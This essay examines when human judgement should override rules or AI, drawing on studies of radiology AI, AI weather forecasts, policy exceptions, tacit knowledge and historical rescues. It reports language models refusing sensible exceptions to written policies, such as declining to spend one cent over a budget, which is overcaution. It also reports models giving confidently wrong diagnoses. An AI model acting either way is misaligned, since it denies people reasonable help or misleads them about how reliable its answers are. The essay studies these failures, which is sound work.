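An experiment can avoid the selective-labels problem by showing many people the same past cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray by itself, with an AI model's probabilities for each condition, with the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI model had learned only from images,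 so the history gave the radiologists information that the model lacked.

A patient's history can help a doctor interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

The study scored each answer against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. Showing radiologists the patient's history improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI model's predictions did not improve it on average, although the model was more accurate than 78% of them. The five specialists had also read the histories, so part of the improvement from the histories could come from radiologists reading the same notes as the specialists. According to the paper, the results hold with several other standards.

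The radiologists did pay attention to the model, since their answers moved towards its predictions. Their mistake was in how they combined its evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues describe the process with an equation, which in simplified form is:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from own evidence)

A person who combines the two perfectly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view, so *b* was smaller than *d*, the reverse of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

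Counting the same evidence twice can make a person much too confident. Suppose half of the patients in a group have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 70%, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. The AI also reports 70%, based on the same shadow. She has learned almost nothing new, so she should stay near 70%. If she treats the AI's report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds, gets about 5.4 to 1, and moves to 84%.

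A mathematical analysis shows that advice still helps a person whose only mistake is giving it too little weight, but it can do harm when she ignores its overlap with what she already knows. In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the model was very sure or the radiologist was unsure, and worsened them when the model was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each patient, taking into account the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. It was rarely the radiologist with the AI's advice. If radiologists made no mistakes in combining the evidence, a radiologist with the AI's advice would be the best choice for many more patients.

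The AI model dates from 2019, which is old for this field. The patient's history was valuable in this experiment because the model lacked it, and a newer model that also reads the patient's notes would have some of the information that only the radiologists had here. The main analysis also covers only two broad categories of finding and provides little evidence about rare diseases.

### Does more experience help?

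There is only weak evidence that the most experienced people are best at knowing when to overrule a program. In the comparisons that Grove and colleagues collected, formulas kept their advantage regardless of how experienced the clinicians were. Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between a judge's years of experience and performance against the program. Judges who had previously had a career in the police were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group, and no other personal characteristic predicted performance.

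Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, had IT support workers solve problems both by hand and with an algorithmic tool. Only workers with a moderate amount of experience did significantly better with the tool. Novices had trouble recognizing when its advice was wrong. The most experienced workers were best at recognizing bad advice, but they often rejected good advice too. In interviews, they said they felt more responsible for what might go wrong if they followed the tool's advice.

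These results concern how well people use advice, which is a little different from how well they perform when it fails. The veterans in that study might still perform best when the tool breaks down.

### A test for knowledge that no algorithm has

An expert can be less accurate than a program overall and still know things that the program doesn't take into account. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a way to test for this. The test groups cases that no algorithm of a given kind can tell apart. If the expert's judgements still separate good outcomes from bad ones within such a group, the expert must be using something that those algorithms don't capture.

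Suppose the water plant's sensors gave practically identical readings on 50 occasions. The operator called the water dirty on 20 of them and clean on 30. Laboratory samples show that it was dirty on 12 of the 20 (60%) and 3 of the 30 (10%). A program that sees only the readings can do no better than give a 30% probability of dirty water each time, so it cannot separate the occasions as the operator did.

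This might still be luck. To check, an analyst can shuffle the operator's 50 calls at random among the 50 occasions, thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled calls separate dirty water from clean as well as the real ones did. If that almost never happens, the operator knows something that the readings do not contain. She may have smelled the water or noticed the colour of the river on her way to work.

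In a study of X-ray diagnosis, algorithms often beat radiologists on average, but the radiologists' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The study's method identifies these patients in advance, so a hospital would know which ones to send to a radiologist.

A positive result means that the expert adds something beyond a particular set of inputs. Software might still match her if engineers can install a sensor for whatever she is noticing. The test also works poorly for exceptional cases because it needs many similar cases with known outcomes, and a solvent spill that happens once in thirty years has no similar cases in the records.

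### Why direct evidence is thin

The simplest way to find out whether people beat a rule in exceptional cases would be an experiment that gives some of those cases to the rule and others to people. Rarity makes this difficult. At the invented water plant, the rule is right in 40% of exceptional cases and the operator in 75%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there, and they accept a 5% risk of seeing one that is not. With those standards, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

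*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.40)² ≈ 27.4

The comparison needs 56 exceptional cases, 28 for the rule and 28 for the operator. If 0.5% of decisions are exceptional, the plant would have to make about 11,000 decisions to produce them, which is possible. If only one in 100,000 were exceptional, it would have to make 5.6 million.

A gap of 35 percentage points is also unusually wide. If the rule were right in 60% of exceptional cases, the experiment would need 149 cases in each group, or about 60,000 decisions even at the higher rate of exceptions. The plant could reduce the number of cases needed by recording what both the rule and the operator would do in each one. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 33 cases would then be enough to detect the original 35-point gap.

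The calculation treats all exceptional cases as one kind, but a fouled sensor and a solvent spill have little in common. An operator might be excellent at spotting a fouled sensor and unable to handle a solvent spill, and an average over both would hide this. Pooling records from many plants gives more cases but also mixes more kinds together.

People also tend to decide which cases were exceptional after they know the outcome. If engineers look closely at a case only because the rule got it wrong, the cases they collect will make the rule look worse than it is. Accident files are biased in favor of automation, because investigators rarely write a long report about a flight on which the crew corrected the automation and landed. The Lion Air crew who overcame the MCAS fault became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

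Overruling a machine can prevent people from learning whether it was right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) built a mathematical model of a decision-maker who supervises a machine, such as a doctor whose software recommends for or against a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right if she orders the biopsy, but usually not if she overrules a recommendation to do one, because nobody examines the tissue. She therefore judges the machine only by the cases in which she acted. In the model, she may keep overruling it from time to time forever without discovering whether it is better than she is. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that it is better.

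An organisation can avoid this more easily when it can readily check whether the person or the rule was right. The water company can send a sample to the laboratory every time the rule stops a line, whether or not the operator restarts it, but a hospital cannot take a biopsy from every patient just to measure how often its doctors and its rule are right.

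## How well do today's AI models handle rare and difficult cases?

Much of the evidence that software beats experts on average comes from simple or old programs, such as the bail program and the radiologists' X-ray model. The general AI models behind today's chatbots were trained on far more text and images. They do better than doctors on some tests of rare disease, but on hard scans they often give the wrong diagnosis with full confidence.

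### Why learned models do worse on scarce cases

Engineers train a model by adjusting its numbers until its total error over past cases is small. Common cases make up most of that total, so getting the rare ones right reduces it only slightly. Suppose that among a hospital's 100,000 chest X-rays, 3,000 show pneumonia and 30 show a rare malformation of the lung's blood vessels that casts a similar shadow. Mislabeling all 30 malformations as pneumonia would lower a model's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

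If pneumonia and the rarer condition look alike on the image, pneumonia is the sensible guess, because 99% of patients with such a shadow have it. A model can avoid misdiagnosing the rarer condition only if something in the image distinguishes the two, such as a large vessel leading into the shadow. Thirty examples may be too few for a model to learn that sign.

The same imbalance can make a model's confidence misleading. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but it could have been right about 895 of 980 patients with common conditions and only 5 of 20 with rare ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites a study by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which letting a model abstain when its confidence was low did harm for under-represented conditions, even when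 the average error in its confidence looked small.

### What broader training can add

General models may narrow this gap because they learn from descriptions as well as from cases. Unlike Meehl's formula, a language model could allow for the professor's broken leg, because it has learned from ordinary writing how such an injury limits people. A condition that appears three times in one hospital's archive may have hundreds of published case reports, many of which describe the sign that identifies it.

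Someone still has to tell an AI model about a relevant physical finding, such as a problem with a patient's leg. A model that can recite the textbook description of a medical sign may also fail to notice it in an image, and researchers can measure this failure.

### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a test of difficult scans built by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 cases from scans that colleagues at several institutions had submitted. Four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave a single diagnosis per case and earned half a point for a partly correct one. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1%.

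Some errors fit the scarce-data explanation. GPT-5 tended to explain unusual chest images as common acute conditions such as pneumonia. Datta and colleagues think this is probably because public datasets contain so many of these conditions, though they inferred this from the model's written reasoning and had no access to its training data. Other errors had more to do with perceiving the image. In one patient, GPT-5 missed a ballooning at the end of the ureter that was clearly visible to radiologists, and reported cysts in kidneys that looked normal. At its highest effort setting, the model took about six times as long as at its lowest, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%.

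The trainees' overall score of 45% is doubtful because it is lower than their score on every type of scan. The paper reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which gives an average of about 56% when weighted by the number of cases.

In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, reported that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. If the trainees really scored about 56%, the model roughly matched them but did not clearly surpass them. Either way, the best AI score had risen by at least 21 points in about three months.

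### Scoring "I don't know"

Scoring by raw accuracy rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. The second version, RadLE 2.0, changed the scoring in 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the laboratory tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. High-confidence answers earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

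Each case is worth up to ten points, for a maximum of 2,000. The two readers below are invented, and both give every answer with full confidence.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who always answers | 120 | 80 | 0 | 400 |
| Reader who passes when unsure | 100 | 20 | 80 | 800 |

The second reader gets fewer diagnoses right but scores twice as many points. Under this scheme, a fully confident answer gains points on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is lenient for medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a right one does good.

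On the main measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and nearly matched the radiologists, but it scored no more than 758 on the main measure, mostly because it was too confident when it was wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain MRI, cites audits that found the same weakness, with average stated confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 on wrong answers.

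RadLE 2.0 also has a handover index, which rates how well a model could share the work with a specialist. It combines how reliable the model's answers are when it decides alone, what share of cases it decides alone, and how successfully it passes uncertain cases to a radiologist. A model could easily score well on just one of these. It would make no errors if it handed over every case, for example, but it would save nobody any work. If it answered every case, it would pass none of its mistakes to a radiologist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on this index, so a different model led on each of the three measures. The radiologists themselves earned just under half of the available points, which means handing over a case does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

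It is unclear whether specialised training helps. The Decoder reports that models built for medicine attempted nearly every case in RadLE 2.0 and were often wrong. But the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the developer of a model trained for radiology, found that no general-purpose model passed any sheet of questions in the style of past British radiologists' examinations. The developer estimated the pass marks itself and used an AI model to grade some answers, so its finding needs independent confirmation.

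Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests several newer models and penalises unsafe diagnoses and failures to escalate. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, though its lead over the next four models was within the margin of error. The weakest, a small older model, scored −116.6, which is lower than the score for sending every patient to a doctor. The two models that had led the test's first version came 9th and 19th of 20, so rankings in this field become outdated quickly.

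However, the test's answer key is weak evidence because AI models wrote it, including some of the ranked models. Cortico also set some cases aside, and these were harder. Under the answer key, 27.0% of the models' answers on them were unsafe, compared with 14.8% on the cases Cortico kept.

### Rare diseases: where AI beats doctors

Software has done much better on rare diseases when it receives the patient's findings in writing. In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe DeepRare, which connects language models to more than 40 tools for searching medical literature and databases. They compared it with five physicians who each had more than ten years' experience with rare diseases. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in about 64% of cases, compared with about 55% for the physicians.

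The gap is large for a comparison with specialists in their own field. A plausible reason is that a physician may see only a small fraction of the thousands of rare diseases in a career. These diseases are well documented, and DeepRare can search the published descriptions of all of them for each patient.

The gap between AI and doctors was larger in an earlier study. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises that require asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly at its most accurate setting, while practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists and were not allowed to look anything up, so the comparison is weak evidence of how specialists perform at work.

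In both studies, somebody had already examined the patient and described the findings. In Radiology's Last Exam, the model had to find the abnormality in the image itself. This difference probably explains much of why software wins in the first kind of test and loses in the second. It also suggests dividing the work so that a doctor examines the patient and the software searches for diseases that fit the findings.

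### Hard cases and unforeseen cases

None of these tests measures how well anyone handles an unforeseen case, because the organisers must already know the right answer to score a response. The first version of Radiology's Last Exam included only cases that both of the radiologists choosing them had seen in the previous five years, and whose images led to a single diagnosis. Datta and colleagues excluded cases with a wide range of possible diagnoses. The cases that remained are hard but not necessarily rare. One that GPT-5 failed and Gemini 3.0 Pro later solved was acute appendicitis, one of the most common surgical emergencies.

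This selection probably favours the radiologists, since they face only conditions that radiologists already recognise. They would lose that advantage with an unfamiliar virus or an implant that no reader has seen. The rare-disease studies have a similar limit, because they cannot include patients whose disease nobody identified.

A condition that is rare in a model's training images may still be in standard radiology textbooks. If so, it makes sense to hand the case to a radiologist. If nobody has seen the condition before, handing over the case may still help, because a doctor can order another test or question the patient. But radiologists' high scores on known conditions are not evidence that they will diagnose a new one correctly.

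### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting comes closer to testing how AI models handle unforeseen cases. A record temperature is higher than any in the past data for that place and season, and forecasts can soon be checked against thermometer readings. Physics-based models use equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change, and those equations still hold at record temperatures. AI models learn from decades of past weather and often forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do.

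*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with HRES, the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast. HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated both how often records would fall and by how much. Co-author Sebastian Engelke told Carbon Brief (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*) that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data.

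Results for individual events were more mixed. In a May 2026 presentation of the work, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the paths of cyclones more accurately than HRES, but the storms' strength less accurately. The models also did well on the North American winter storm of 2021 and badly on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), where some of the work was done, lists possible remedies, such as adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics.

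Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 50% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 50% chance of 42°C, and the local record is 40°C, they would forecast 39°C and miss any record. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would show either 36°C or 42°C and would catch the record half the time, but that does not mean it contains more information about the risk.

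Weather services issue a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, and use the spread to estimate probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared the physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ensembles from two AI systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on land temperatures throughout 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the two AI systems scored 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble on a standard measure of probability forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the AI ensembles, the range was 9% to 21%.

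A routine statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, as low as the AI systems'. But the corrected ensemble also forecast many more records than occurred, and its probabilities were still worse overall than the AI systems'.

The result depends partly on which temperatures count as true. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 796,000 and 623,000 heat records, but only about 317,000 records appear in both. The AI systems clearly outperformed the physics-based system on the first reconstruction, but the results were mixed on the second. To resolve this, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI systems again did better. But about half of the records at those stations were hotter than anything the AI ensembles had forecast, and more than 60% were hotter than anything the physics-based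 ensemble had forecast.

The newer evidence on heat favours AI, and the earlier result reflects a type of model whose output is an average. But the newer evidence covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI can forecast cyclones or extreme rainfall beyond the historical record. Most heat records also exceed the old one by a small margin, so they only test forecasts slightly outside the data. A solvent spill at a plant whose software has only dealt with mud is much further outside that software's data.

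These comparisons are also between two kinds of software, so they don't show whether the meteorologists who adjust forecasts before a warning goes out do better than either.

### Exceptions to a written policy

Sometimes the software has all the facts and the rule is the difficulty. Companies now let language models act on written policies, which raises Fuller's problem of the truck in the park again. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared what models and people said they would do when following a stated policy to the letter would be impractical or self-defeating.

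In one scenario, a shopper has instructions to spend no more than $10 on flour for a friend's birthday cake, and the flour costs $10.01. Most people would buy it, but the models tended to refuse. Even models that were good at reasoning followed the policy much more strictly than people did, so the problem was not a lack of general ability.

The researchers tried three ways to bring the models closer to human judgement. Giving them an ethical framework in the prompt failed, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Further training on human decisions worked much better, and examples that included people's reasons were far more effective than examples with only a yes or no. Models trained on those reasons also made more human-like decisions in new kinds of scenario.

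A plausible explanation is that a bare "yes" to the flour doesn't show what justified it. It could have been the one-cent difference, the birthday or the shopper's dislike of wasted trips, and each would lead to a different decision next time. Including the reason with the answer gives the model this missing information.

The study used models from early 2025 and scenarios in which the sensible choice was fairly obvious, so current models may be less rigid. Agreement with most people is also a debatable standard for judging a model. Schauer's argument for rules applies here, since an employer may want a strict limit because it doesn't trust the buyer to judge. A model that has learned to make exceptions may also be easier to talk into a bad one, for instance by a customer who invents an emergency.

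This kind of training also relies on people being able to explain their exceptions. That is easy with a one-cent difference but hard when the exception depends on tacit knowledge.

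## What do experienced operators know that the rules leave out?

An operator may notice that a pump sounds wrong without being able to say what is wrong with the sound. Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives everyday examples of this kind of knowledge. Polanyi knew how to ride a bicycle and how to swim, but he could not tell anyone how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. Similarly, few people could describe a friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

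Tacit knowledge matters in deciding who should have authority because a designer can only build a rule from what someone has put into words. An operator may therefore be right to override a rule even if she can't give her manager a good explanation.

### Why some knowledge stays unspoken

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise that a newcomer needs telling. At the water plant, the whole night shift might know that one sensor reads high after a filter wash, while the engineers who wrote the turbidity rule don't.

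Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle or an operator's feel for a pipe's vibration under her hand. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group, and Collins's standard example is knowing how to use a language. He also discusses a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but how far a loaf may vary and still count as good depends on the people who bake and eat it.

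In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective tacit knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He adds that all three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. Collins had seen this in the early 1970s among scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they learned from one another was relational, so somebody could have told them.

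If the same is true at the plant, some of what the operator "just knows" doesn't justify giving her authority over the rule, because the company could ask the night shift about the filter wash and correct the rule.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied people who have to use such knowledge quickly. For the US Army, they interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. The officers described each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline with them and asked what they had noticed at each point and what else they could have done.

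This gave them 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action were open. The officers rarely saw these moments as choices, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternative. In 127 cases the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way. In 18 he compared options, and in 11 he had to devise a response to something unfamiliar. He decided in under a minute in 132 of the 156 cases.

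In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, a fire commander uses the smoke, the building and the spread of the flames to recognise a type of fire he knows from hundreds of others. Once he recognises the type, he knows the likely cause, what should happen next and the usual response. If he has any doubt, he imagines carrying out the response and looks for problems. If he finds none, he acts. Otherwise he adjusts the response, or drops it and considers the next most common one.

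In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign below a highway overpass. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device had the same problem. He then ordered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He reached this decision in less than a minute. The belt was too big, the woman slipped out of it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

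A commander can also use his expectations to notice that he has misread a fire. A lieutenant's crew sprayed what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect. The room was very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

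The study relied on officers' memories of events, some more than five years old, and the team did not measure how well its members agreed when sorting the decisions. Klein and colleagues set out to describe how commanders decide and did not score whether they decided correctly, so the 127 recognised cases show how common recognition is but not how often it succeeds.

One fire, at an oil pumping station, was unlike anything its commanders had seen. It burned for almost a week, and they eventually brought in consultants. Recognition was least available in this most exceptional case, where the commanders used it for 10 of 22 decisions, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents.

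### When intuition deserves trust

Klein later spent several years working out where he disagreed with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for research on the errors of intuitive judgement, and both were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

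A burning building meets the first condition because it probably gives signs before it collapses. The stock market doesn't, because a share's price already reflects any public sign of its future value. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. The bail judges who did worse than a simple program fit this pattern, since they seldom learn what happened to the people they released.

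People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would get typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues by hand without washing in between, and so infected them.

The two psychologists also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same to her. A company deciding whether to trust an operator's hunch should ask how often she has faced such cases and whether she found out how they ended.

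### What carries over to rare cases

Rare cases can meet the first condition, since solvent behaves in water as chemistry predicts, however seldom anyone spills it. The second condition is harder to meet. If five operators share the 100 exceptional cases in the invented figures for the plant, and those cases fall into ten kinds, each operator will have seen each kind twice on average. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

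Some of what people learn from ordinary cases still helps in rare ones. An operator who has heard a healthy pump several thousand times knows the normal sound well enough to notice when it changes. Klein regards the ability to spot an anomaly as a mark of expertise. The lieutenant in the burning house had this ability, and he saved his crew without ever working out where the fire was. Experts also understand causes, so they can imagine how an untried action would turn out. Experienced commanders have discussed and imagined many more fires than they have fought.

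Skill in one task often doesn't extend to a related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail, and auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Some signs of infection in newborns are even the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who relied on her experience with adults would be misled.

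An operator's experience with ordinary cases gives more reason to trust her sense that something is wrong than her idea of what to do about it. A rule that let her stop the process whenever she was uneasy would depend less on her judgement than one that let her choose any action.

### Why interviewing experts stalls

Asking operators what they know and adding their answers to the rules can be slow. The builders of expert systems tried this in the 1970s and 1980s, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called it the bottleneck in their work.

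Experts tend to give rules whose conditions only an expert can check. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is good advice, but it takes skill to know when a roof is about to collapse. One commander in the fire study ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy. Klein and colleagues remark that every roof feels spongy to inexperienced people, and that nobody can describe the difference. They found no rule that a complete novice could have applied safely.

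Experienced operators explain the exceptions to a rule only when someone asks. In one ordinary house fire, the commander sent a hose crew in through the front to attack the source, apparently following the standard procedure. When questioned further, he explained that going round the back might have been quicker but would have driven the fire deeper into the house. He then added that the back might be the right choice if the house was empty, not worth saving, or close to other buildings. Collecting knowledge this way is slow, as each interview took about two hours and analysing a single incident took another three to seven.

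Experts may also be wrong about their own reasons, and when pressed for a rule, they may give a plausible one that they don't follow. Researchers get better results by asking about particular incidents. Kahneman and Klein describe work by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter with nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could often detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Going through specific cases with them revealed a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and new nurses now learn the cues in training. Much of what had looked like instinct was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

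### Can judgement be coded, or learned?

Some philosophers think the best part of human judgement can never be reduced to rules. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) follows Aristotle in describing a person of good judgement as someone who sees what a situation calls for without working it out from rules. Such a person also recognises when a rule should not apply, which Wood and Rebera think takes more than applying another rule. In their main example, targeting software may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, which might make a human soldier hold fire.

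They argue that these abilities cannot be codified, because otherwise engineers would probably have built them into the software by now. This argument is weak, because knowledge may also stay out of software when collecting it takes a lot of work or when nobody has noticed that it exists. The newborn nurses' cues, for example, were missing from the textbooks until somebody spent the time to find them.

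A more serious reply is that software no longer needs rules. No one can write down how to recognise a face, but phones can do it because engineers trained a model on examples. Even simple models can learn an expert's judgement this way. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because, unlike the clinicians, they applied the same weights every time.

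This reply is strongest against claims about somatic knowledge, such as the feel of a roof, as long as a sensor can register what the expert feels. It also has some force against Collins's claim about collective knowledge. He used language as his example, and language models have since learned to write fluently from human text. But they have not learned what a group never wrote down, such as how much cloudiness the town's hospital will tolerate before it complains.

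Wood and Rebera can answer this reply because they are writing about learned models, not rule-based systems. They argue that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might matter to a decision to kill. The problem they describe is a shortage of examples, not that judgement cannot be codified, and it also affects people, since few soldiers have come across an enemy bathing. But soldiers can draw on a lifetime of experience outside the army, which a system trained only on images of targets lacks. It would take experiments, rather than a philosophical argument like theirs, to show whether a model with much broader training would notice the bather and give that fact the right weight. Wood and Rebera also hold that only people can bear responsibility for a decision, which would be a reason to keep a person in authority even if software judged better.

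### Four rescues

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, blew apart minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments pierced a fuel tank in the left wing and cut wiring. The aircraft's software displayed dozens of fault messages, many with a procedure attached, and the five pilots in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through them. They declined to carry out some procedures that called for moving fuel between tanks, because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, has said he stopped counting what had failed and asked what still worked, as if he were flying a small, simple aircraft. He tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. The aircraft stopped with little runway to spare, and nobody was hurt.

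None of the pilots had practised this failure. They relied on a general understanding of how flying metal damages pipes, and on having the time and fuel to think. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had moved the fuel. The autopilot did much of the flying, so the credit belongs partly to the software.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that the system was new. He could not have been using trained recognition, because nobody had ever seen a nuclear missile attack to learn from. He later said he had been about 50 percent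 sure the alarm was false.

People in such posts can also introduce errors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses Petrov's case alongside one that CNN reported in September 2026. An analyst using AI wrote an entirely false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when someone found the mistake. CNN did not explain how the analyst had used the AI or how the error was found.

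In *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, written for Sweden's radiation safety authority, Lackman and Söderlund (2013) looked for such cases in nuclear power and described two. In one, at Vandellòs in Spain in 1989, a turbine failure started a fire that destroyed electrical cables and melted the pipes carrying compressed air to the valves. The reactor shut down automatically but still needed cooling, and its temperature came within 5°C of the point at which cooling could have failed completely. Each valve also had a handwheel, so staff turned them by hand and restored heat removal the next day.

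At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant knocked out part of the emergency power supply. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but two of its four diesel generators failed to start, and the operators lost the display showing whether the control rods were in place. They connected those two generators by hand after 22 minutes. Two of the four power systems had kept working, but Lackman and Söderlund report that a meltdown would have been likely if all four had failed and nobody had acted within eight hours.

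Judging by the descriptions, tacit knowledge played only a small part in both nuclear cases. The operators needed to know the plant, but they also needed handwheels and a manual switch, which designers could easily have left out.

### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, operators made an accident worse by overriding an automatic safety system. After a routine fault, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut them back within minutes.

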